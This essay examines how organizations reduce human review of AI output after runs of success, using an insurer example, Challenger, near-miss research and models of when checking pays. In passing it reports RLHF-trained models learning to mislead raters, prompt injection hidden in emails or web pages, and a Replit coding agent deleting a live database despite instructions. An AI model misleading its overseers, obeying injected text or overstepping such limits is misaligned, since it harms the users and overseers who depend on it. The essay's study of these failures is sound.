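Qi and Wang (2026) make a similar case with a mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. A worker with limited time chooses how many projects to take on and how much effort to put into each. As the AI improves, a worker who judges its ability correctly does best by spending less effort on each project and finishing more of them, and total output rises. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts effort too much, and over some range a better AI then leads to worse results overall. A worker who underestimates it still gains from a better AI, but more slowly.

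People make both mistakes, and the model doesn't show which is more common. Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected many good recommendations, while the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident in code that didn't work. Reviewers who rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong have little chance to correct either mistake.

Hollnagel recommends insisting on thoroughness, rather than leaving the trade to individual judgment, where work passes from one part of a system to another and a mistake would do serious damage. For the insurer, one such point is just before it mails a letter that promises or denies cover.

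## How does a run of successes lead an organization to cut checks?

Suppose the insurer goes two years without a letter causing serious harm. Each month its reviewers find about 80 errors, and the complaints desk deals with the other 20. At budget time, a manager asks whether the company still needs people to read all 10,000 letters.

The manager can't tell from the record whether the insurer has more protection than it needs, because the record contains no months with fewer reviewers. The two quiet years are evidence about the AI, the reviewers and the complaints desk working together. Without any review, about 100 wrong letters would have gone out each month, twice as many as the complaints desk can handle.

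The benefits of review are also harder to see than its costs. Nobody hears from a policyholder whose letter a reviewer corrected before it went out, but the reviewers' salaries appear in the accounts every month.

### Fine-tuning at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had continued launching shuttles even though O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights.

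Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that past successes had changed decision-makers' beliefs about the chances of future success. Engineers and managers had partly conflicting goals and were both trying to learn from experience, which resulted in what the paper calls fine-tuning. Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until a serious failure occurs.

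The insurer could fine-tune its review by lowering the sampling rate ten percentage points at a time. Each cut would let about eight more wrong letters through.

| Sampling rate | Escaped errors a month | Margin below the complaints desk's limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 28 | 22 |
| 80% | 36 | 14 |
| 70% | 44 | 6 |
| 60% | 52 | None |

The first three cuts cause no serious harm, so each seems to justify the next. The fourth is no larger than the others, but it takes the insurer past its limit. Organizations don't always keep cutting "until a serious failure occurs," though. An insurer that counted the wrong letters reaching its complaints desk might see the number rising and stop at 70%.

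The O-rings on earlier flights had eroded by no more than a third of their radius, and experiments suggested that a ring would fail only after eroding by a full radius. NASA officials therefore spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the erosion was a clue that something was wrong. The rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so nobody could safely assume that the erosion would stop at a third on the next flight.

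### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more cultural explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually comes to seem acceptable. At NASA, each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage did not threaten the flight.

Vaughan also explained why the warnings did not stop this process. Some problems were so unusual that people thought they were unlikely to happen again. Others happened so often that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Claims reviewers could dismiss errors in the same two ways. They might treat a letter that cites the wrong country's law as a one-off, and a letter that omits the garage exclusion as the AI's normal behavior on garage claims.

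Starbuck and Milliken stress how experience changes people's estimates of risk, while Vaughan stresses how a group comes to share a view of what is normal. This difference matters for prevention because better statistics might correct a manager's estimate but may not help if everyone in the office has already agreed that garage errors don't count.

### When a lucky escape counts as a success

Suppose a letter wrongly promises a customer that their garage is covered, and no storm comes that year. The customer never makes a claim, so the letter enters the track record as one more correct output. If a storm had come, the same letter would have led to a dispute.

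Psychologists call an event like this a near miss, because only chance prevented the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

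In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, even though surviving a danger can be a sensible reason to lower it. If so, a manager could correctly tell an auditor that 1% of letters are wrong and still feel comfortable cutting review.

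How people see a near miss also affects how they judge later danger. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. Seeing it as a disaster that *almost* happened has the opposite effect. After a wrong letter that caused no loss, an insurer could therefore tell the team what it would have cost if the storm had come.

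The experiments with space missions used hypothetical cases, so they don't show how managers behave when their own budgets are at stake. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data on real decisions from the 1970s, which suggest that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their flood insurance lapse.

Other research found that a harmless outcome had less of an effect on people's caution. PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, describes a study of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached, but the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions.

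### How a cut changes the evidence

Suppose the insurer's manager lowers the sampling rate from 100% to 10% in one step, while the AI's error rate stays at 1%. The last row shows what happens if the remaining reviewers also become less attentive and their detection rate halves.

| Sampling rate | Detection rate (*d*) | Errors found | Errors found per 1,000 letters read | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
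| 100% | 80% | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| 10% | 80% | 8 | 8 | 92 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 96 |

A dashboard that lists only errors found will show them falling from 80 to 8, and then to 4. The AI will seem to have become 20 times better, although the quality of its letters hasn't changed and almost five times as many wrong ones are reaching customers.

Dividing the errors found by the number of letters read corrects for the smaller sample, but not for the errors that inattentive reviewers miss. Those missed errors still make the AI look better, as they did when reviewers read every letter.

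At a 10% sampling rate, the lapse in attention results in only four more wrong letters being sent. At least at first, it harms the insurer's information more than its customers. The manager had already removed most of the protection by cutting the sampling rate, and the remaining review is useful mainly for showing whether the AI is getting worse.

When an organization checks only a sample of the AI's work, even attentive reviewers would find it harder to notice a rise in errors. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 1% to 1.5%. With full review, the number of errors found each month would rise from about 80 to about 120, which a manager would notice. With a 10% sample, it would rise from about 8 to about 12, but reviewers could find 12 by chance even at the old error rate.

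If the manager is encouraged and cuts the sampling rate again, to 1%, reviewers will read 100 letters a month. Even with *d* back at 80%, they would find no errors at all in about 45% of months, while about 99 wrong letters went out. (How much a clean sample can prove is a statistical question, taken up in "How much does a clean record prove?")

### Seven years of correct tax reports

An accounting firm in Northern Europe stopped checking a reliable system for years, and the system doesn't seem to have failed during that time. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied the firm in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, calling it AccComp to protect its identity. They interviewed 16 people, most of them at the firm, some more than once.

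AccComp kept records of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and the country's accounting rules for recording the loss differ from its tax rules. If accountants don't track the differences, mismatches can build up for years and become hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm began using a program that did most of this work. Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the program followed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. The case is therefore evidence about reliable automation in general, although the accountants were in much the same position as someone checking a good AI.

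The program produced reports in the format of the official tax form. The accountants were legally responsible for them but began sending them to the tax agency without examining them. "There was no danger, because [it] worked," one accountant said. When the agency asked about an unclear item, another copied and pasted the program's suggested answer.

The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that having explanations available made people more comfortable relying on the program, even though they didn't read them. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier, but the accountants at AccComp saw little reason to check.

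The firm's management relaxed too. It had appointed one accountant to attend outside training and keep the others up to date, but it only encouraged the others to attend and never tested their knowledge. One of them recalled tuning out during internal training because the program already handled the rules. The tax agency also rarely asked questions anymore, because the program had eliminated most of the errors that used to prompt them. The accountants therefore lost one of the few occasions when they had to think about the figures.

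In 2015 AccComp replaced the program to simplify its computer systems, and the new system couldn't do this part of the work. The accountant with the training left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the firm's figures. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax values, because the old program had done so automatically and the accountants hadn't known it was necessary. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to fix the reports.

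The accountants described the program's work as essentially flawless, so reading every report might have caught almost nothing, and the study does not show that skipping the checks let errors through. The firm did lose the ability to do the work or judge it, which mattered only when the program was gone. AccComp's team leader still thought the program had been highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila's summary.

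The researchers found the case by accident while studying automation more generally, and much of the evidence comes from people's memories of how they had worked years before. The case shows how checks can lapse at a successful firm, but not how often this happens.

### The reported use of Lavender

A much more serious case is the Israeli army's selection of targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The account comes mainly from anonymous officers, and the army disputes central parts of it.

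*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, reported on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI program called Lavender that, in the first weeks of the war, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war the army let staff adopt the program's lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them.

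Ynetnews, an Israeli news site summarizing a Guardian report, wrote that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90% were accurate, and that the army then approved extensive use. An officer identified only as B. described a similar sequence in remarks that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted from +972. B. said that staff at first checked that the machine wasn't making mistakes, but later "we only checked that [the target] was a man," and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

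If the officers' account is right, the army stopped requiring an examination of each case even though the sample had found that one name in ten was wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the figure doesn't show how many of them the army attacked. Only examining each case could show which names were wrong.

The remaining check, confirming that the target was male, was also badly suited to catching Lavender's errors. B. said that most of them came from people passing on their phones, for example to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not detect a switch from one man to another.

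Success was at most part of the reason for checking less. Officers described constant pressure to produce more targets. One defended the practice by saying that investigating every suspected junior militant was not worth the time and staff, and that the army was willing to accept the errors. This is closer to deliberately trading accuracy for speed than to complacency, and the people put at risk had no say in it.

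In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

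The army's statement and the officers' account contradict each other about what Lavender is. They also differ on human review, partly because the army described what its rules require while the officers described what they did, and staff can skip an examination that the rules still require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the army gives access to its systems.

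### Why it is hard to put checks back

A company may no longer have the people to restore review if a cut goes badly, even though a manager may have seen the cut as a reversible experiment. A reviewer who reads 60 letters a day gets through roughly 1,200 a month, so the insurer needs about eight reviewers to read everything and only one to read a tenth. Once it has moved the other seven to different jobs, it would have to recruit and train replacements while about 92 wrong letters went out each month.

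The manager would also have to justify the cost with evidence from the smaller sample, and seven salaries are harder to request when reviewers find eight errors a month than when they find 80.

The reviewers who stay may lose skill. AccComp had to rebuild its accountants' knowledge by studying old records, reverse-engineering the program's spreadsheets and making training compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm began replacing the program. The surviving records helped, as did the supplier's consultants, who still knew how to do the work. An organization whose AI supplier also relied on AI might not find anyone with that knowledge.

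A more direct measurement comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers did *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced such a system.

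Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but we can't tell from the study whether AI caused it. The researchers compared different patients at different times, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centers also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Nobody knows how many patients really had adenomas, so the figures are not detection rates in the sense of *d*.

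Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for a change within three months. Doctors might still know what an adenoma looks like but have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen. A study that followed the same doctors after they stopped using AI could help to tell lost habits from lost knowledge, since habits may come back faster.

### Is it deviance if nobody broke a rule?

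Willison (2025) highlighted *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI agents take consequential actions based on output the companies have no good reason to trust. The actions usually turn out well, so the companies become less cautious or skip human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time."

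Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as an email or a web page. He argues that companies confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security. A clean record is weaker evidence of security against attacks than of a low rate of ordinary errors like the insurer's. A system that makes random mistakes in 1% of letters will keep making them, so reviewers can find them, but an attacker may not try anything until the checks are gone.

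The comparison with NASA is inexact because Challenger's engineers departed from a technical expectation that the O-rings would not erode, while many companies using AI agents have never written down how much review they need. If an insurer's only rule is that a person must approve every letter, a reviewer who approves each one after ten seconds has followed it. And if management formally lowers the sampling rate to 10%, reviewers who read one letter in ten are doing what they were told.

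That doesn't rule out Vaughan's term. In her account, the people at NASA did not see themselves as deviant either, and flying with the flaws looked deviant only to outsiders after the accident. People can depart from an assumption behind a decision as well as from a written rule. For Rehberger, the assumption is that software output is reliable enough to act on, and he thinks this does not hold for AI models.

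"Deviance" requires an earlier standard. Otherwise, it just means checking less than a critic would like. Suppose the insurer approved its AI on the understanding that no more than 50 wrong letters a month would reach customers. Letting 92 through departs from that standard, even if every reviewer follows the new sampling rule. If the insurer never set a limit, an auditor can still say that protection has fallen, but can't say what the company has deviated from.

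## At what error rate does checking stop paying?

An insurer that wants to set a limit before it cuts review has to weigh the time reviewers spend against the harm wrong letters do. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, gives a simple model that measures both in minutes of somebody's work and treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there.

### Checking as a search

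Suppose a draft contains one error. Lijo assumes that a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to find it in any given minute, however long they have already looked. If the average time to find it is *κ* (the Greek letter kappa), the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

If *κ* is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer new errors with each extra minute.

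The exponential formula comes from submarine hunting. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) credits it to Bernard Koopman and traces the field to the work he and his colleagues did for the US Navy in the Second World War. Lijo's results are the simplest case of a solution that Koopman (1957) published for dividing search effort among many places. Industrial engineers have also used search models to calculate how fast inspectors should work, as in *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*.

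The model must also include the time that errors take up. Repairing an error the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes, while an error the reviewer misses takes up *c* minutes later, often for someone else. Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes.

At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of roughly *q*/*κ* of turning up an error, so it saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes on average. The check is worth starting only if that is more than the one minute it takes, which means that *q* must be higher than

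*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

This is the break-even error rate. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes (ten hours), so the break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

If *q* is above the break-even rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only one minute. The best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q* / break-even rate), where ln is the natural logarithm. At an error rate of 10%, *q* is 11.8 times the break-even rate, and the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes. At 1%, *q* is 1.18 times that rate, and the reviewer should stop after 50 seconds.

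| Error rate (*q*) | Best checking time | Detection rate (*d*) | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 10 |

### Faster but not cleaner

The last column shows that the number of escaped errors doesn't change as the AI improves from 30% wrong to 1% wrong. The reviewer spends longer checking a worse AI's draft, but always stops when the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 0.85%. Until the AI's error rate falls to the break-even rate, improving the AI only saves review time. Below that rate, nobody checks, so further improvement reduces the number of errors that reach the customer.

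The table also shows why a low detection rate doesn't prove carelessness. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who makes the best use of their time misses 85% of the errors, and Moray and Inagaki would not call that reviewer complacent.

An organization can reduce escaped errors from an AI that still needs checking by making the checks easier. If showing the source beside each claim halves *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate and the number of escaped errors also halve. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer finishes sooner, after about 8 minutes instead of 12. But at 1%, the reviewer should check for longer, about two minutes instead of 50 seconds, because each minute of checking now catches more errors.

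The opposite could happen if errors become harder to spot as the AI improves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that when human raters' judgment was imperfect, models trained to win their approval learned to persuade people even when the answers were wrong. Those models are old now. In Lijo's model, if a new AI's errors take twice as long to find, twice as many escape, provided the AI still needs checking.

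The flat column also depends on a search that never quite finishes. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, accepted the exponential formula as fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. Office checks often do finish. Suppose a brief contains nine figures, each equally likely to be the wrong one, and each takes three minutes to look up. A full check takes 27 minutes and finds every error. If an escaped error is as bad as losing 600 minutes, the break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check everything, and no errors escape. If the AI's error rate falls to 4%, the reviewer should check nothing, and 4% of briefs go out wrong. The better AI makes the work faster but less accurate, as in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters.

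Factories have a similar rule. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the version that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a bad one. If the share of bad parts is higher than the result, it should inspect every part, and otherwise none.

### The cost of trusting too much

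So far the reviewer has known the true error rate. Suppose instead that the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. The costs are the same as in Lijo's first example.

The reviewer checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. Including the repairs they no longer make, they finish about 12 minutes sooner, which the organization's timesheets show as a saving. But 8.5% of drafts now go out wrong instead of 0.85%, which adds an average of about 46 minutes per draft later. The organization therefore loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft overall.

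Lijo proves that the direction of this result doesn't depend on the exponential formula. However the chance of finding an error depends on checking time, someone who underestimates *q* never checks for longer, or lets fewer errors through, than someone who knows the true *q*. The size of the loss depends on the formula. The 33.5-minute figure applies only if the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time. The next table uses Lijo's model to extend the comparison to more accurate AIs.

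| True error rate | Loss per draft if the reviewer believes it is ten times lower | Loss per draft if the reviewer believes it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 5% | 15.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 2% | 2.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 1% | 4 seconds | 7.0 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 6.4 minutes |

Trusting the AI too little wastes time on checks, but the loss is limited because those checks catch some extra errors. On these figures, Lijo's advice to "be wrong in the paranoid direction" is right only if the AI is wrong more than about 3% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, like the insurer's, someone who trusts the AI too much loses almost nothing, while someone who trusts it too little loses seven minutes a letter.

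A good track record is therefore most dangerous when it no longer describes the AI. If an update raises *q* from 1% to 10% and reviewers still believe the old figure, they lose the full 33.5 minutes a draft. If each escaped error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, they would lose the same amount by believing *q* was 0.1% when it was really 1%.

Reviewers can check too little even when they know the error rate exactly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. As in Dell'Acqua's model, the choice that is best for the worker may be bad for the employer. A better AI can make this worse, because workers who are poor at spotting errors may hand over tasks they would have done better themselves. Overestimating the AI adds to the problem.

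### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Each draft had either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as a number from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo recorded every lookup. Its instructions gave the drafter's error rate and counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures would break even if 4.5% of drafts had an error.

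When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer mostly chose whichever cost less, checking everything or checking nothing. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where the two options cost nearly the same, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upward it always did. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine, which looks much more like Deming's rule than Lijo's gradual curve.

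Partial checks would have been somewhat useful, though. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it caught about a third of the planted errors because it was good at guessing which line to check. But checking either everything or nothing was at most about four minutes per draft worse than making one lookup.

Lijo then had the reviewer check 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, but told it the rate was 3%. It checked about seven fewer of the nine figures per draft than when it knew the true rate, and it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Of the finished briefs, 22.5% contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the times Lijo had set, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

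The reviewer still corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it had not become more willing to accept a bad figure. Its decision to skip checks was reasonable given the 3% error rate it was told, which is below the break-even rate, and it had no other information, but the 3% was wrong. A warning to treat the claimed track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the track record unverified and then checked nothing.

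This small study, by one author, tested one AI model whose instructions stated the costs. It shows that being given a false error rate can make an AI reviewer stop checking, which matters to companies that use AI to check AI. It did not test people, who rarely know the costs and whose trust comes partly from experience.

Earlier research suggests that people would follow such a model only loosely. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people did an inspection task for which researchers had calculated the best strategy. The participants adjusted their standards to the costs and to how common defects were, but often used simpler rules instead.

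### When the break-even rate misleads

The formula's answer depends heavily on *c*, the cost of an escaped error, which few organizations know. With Lijo's other figures and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer should check nothing if an escaped error costs one hour, and should check for 12 minutes if it costs 100 hours. Baudin calls Deming's rule "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a bad part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. For an insurer, much of the cost may fall on a policyholder who never complains.

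The insurer in the running example catches 80% of errors in six minutes, which implies a *κ* of about 3.7 minutes. If the harm from a wrong letter is set at ten hours, the best review time is less than two minutes per letter, and about 63 wrong letters go out each month. But the insurer's complaints desk can handle only 50. In the model, every missed error does the same harm, so it can't account for errors doing much more harm once the desk is over its limit. Six minutes per letter would be the best choice if the harm from a wrong letter were about 31 hours.

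Lijo's model also assumes that each draft has the same chance of error, regardless of earlier errors. In practice, errors often come in groups. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI coding agents at work and predicted errors better when they took earlier ones into account. The analysis was exploratory, and one test covered only 52 errors. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who finds one error should check the next piece of work more carefully, even if the average error rate is below the break-even rate.

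Reviewers can also save time if they have some idea which outputs are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of showing people how uncertain an AI was. When participants saw how uncertain the AI was about an answer as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Without uncertainty information, the amount they checked did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

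A separate problem is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the drafter, especially if both are AIs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a checker that can overrule a vote by nine AI workers. The checker is normally wrong 2% of the time, but in the worst case it is always wrong when the workers share a failure, which is when the organization most needs a check. Lijo's experiment largely avoided this problem because the reviewer could compare planted errors with the companies' actual accounts.

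Rare disasters can change the break-even rate even if *c* seems well known. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 escaped errors each lose a company ten hours, but the other one loses it 10,000 hours. The average loss roughly doubles, and the break-even rate falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. A company that has seen only a few hundred escaped errors may well have seen no disasters, in which case it would set its break-even rate about twice as high as it should.

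Whether checking is worth the effort on average is a poor guide when a single error could put a company out of business. Yan and colleagues recall that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. They regard limits on what the agent can access as the first line of defense, and human supervision as a way to handle the remaining risks.

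Finally, the only value of review in the model is the errors it catches, but reviewing also maintains people's ability to review. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. In its example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But the organization then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organization with the worse checker. The gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods as staff rebuild their skill. The organization foresees the loss of skill and accepts it to save money, so complacency is not the cause. With the better checker, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of the errors during any failure would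 add about 15% to the organization's costs.

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace, but they suggest that the break-even rate is too high for an organization that may need its reviewers' skills later, unless it maintains those skills another way.

Review also shows whether *q* is still below break-even. Papadakis, an engineer who studied Deming's rule in manufacturing, pointed out that the rule assumes continuous monitoring of production, so that no parts made while the process was out of control reach the inspector. In several of the factories he described, the process never became good enough to stop full inspection. An insurer needs a lot of checking to show that its AI's error rate is below break-even in the first place (see "How much does a clean record prove?").

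## How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the insurer installs a new AI system, and its reviewers find nothing wrong with the first 100 letters. The new system could still be no better than the old one, which got 1% of letters wrong. An AI with that error rate would produce 100 correct letters in a row about 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that reviewers never miss an error, and that each letter has the same chance *q* of being wrong, regardless of the others. The chance that *k* letters in a row are all correct is then (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

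Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 letters the answer is close to 3/*k*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Correct outputs in a row | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
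|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 352 | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

In Lijo's example, the break-even error rate is 0.85%, so reviewers need to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find them all correct before they stop checking. At six minutes a letter, that would take one of the insurer's reviewers about six days, which is a short time for a decision that affects 10,000 letters a month.

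The 95% means that if *q* were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It's easy to misread this as a 95% chance that *q* is below the bound.

The test also rejects many good systems. An AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time is below Lijo's break-even rate, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 letters without an error. If one error turns up, the insurer needs about 560 letters in total, with no second error, to support the same claim.

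An AI that is wrong 1% of the time has a 3% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will pass eventually if reviewers keep fixing the error, throwing away the old results and starting the count again. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work on this by Littlewood and Wright. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

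### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers notice only a share *d* of errors. The chance that a letter is wrong *and* a reviewer notices is *q* × *d*, so the rule of three bounds that product at about 3/*k*. Dividing by *d* gives an upper bound on the error rate *q* of about 3/(*kd*). If reviewers catch half of all errors, 300 clean reviews give an upper bound of about 2%, rather than the 1% they would give if reviewers caught every error.

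The correction for missed errors can be much larger. After 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 300 clean reviews would show only that the error rate is below about 20%. Even a sensible reviewer can miss most errors. In Lijo's model, the best check of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time catches only about 15% of errors, so showing that *q* is below 0.85% takes about 2,350 clean reviews instead of 352. An insurer that wants to measure its AI therefore needs to do some reviews more carefully than its daily work justifies.

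A very long clean run can even be a bad sign. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied safety-critical software whose test results may not be independent. They found that an assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean results pile up, because the tests may have been unusually easy or failures may be going undetected.

A simpler calculation shows how this could happen at the insurer. Suppose a manager is sure that the AI gets 1% of letters wrong, and 90% sure that the reviewers are catching 80% of the errors. The manager gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that they have stopped reading and catch none. Attentive reviewers would report 300 clean letters in a row about 9% of the time, whereas reviewers who don't read would always do so. After such a report, the manager should raise the probability that the reviewers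 have stopped reading from 10% to about 55%.

### When nobody complained

Unread letters can add to the record, but only if mistakes in them would be discovered some other way. Suppose one wrong letter in 100 leads to a complaint. Then 9,000 unread letters without a complaint provide only as much evidence as 90 letters that a perfect reviewer read and found no errors in, which puts the error rate below about 3.3%. A manager who counted the unread letters as checked would put the limit at 0.03%, a hundred times lower.

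The insurer probably doesn't know what share of wrong letters lead to complaints, either. For letters that wrongly deny cover, the share may be close to zero, and then even many months without complaints would be almost no evidence that those letters were correct.

Drug companies have a similar problem after a medicine goes on sale, because they depend on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends applying the rule of three to the patients whom researchers studied. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that analysts can allow for under-reporting by repeating their calculations with up to ten times as many cases. That doesn't help with a clean record,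 because multiplying zero cases by ten still gives zero.

### New versions and new cases

The 352 clean letters are evidence about only one version of the AI. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that any change to a program restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the old results. An update that fixes one error may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, another fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

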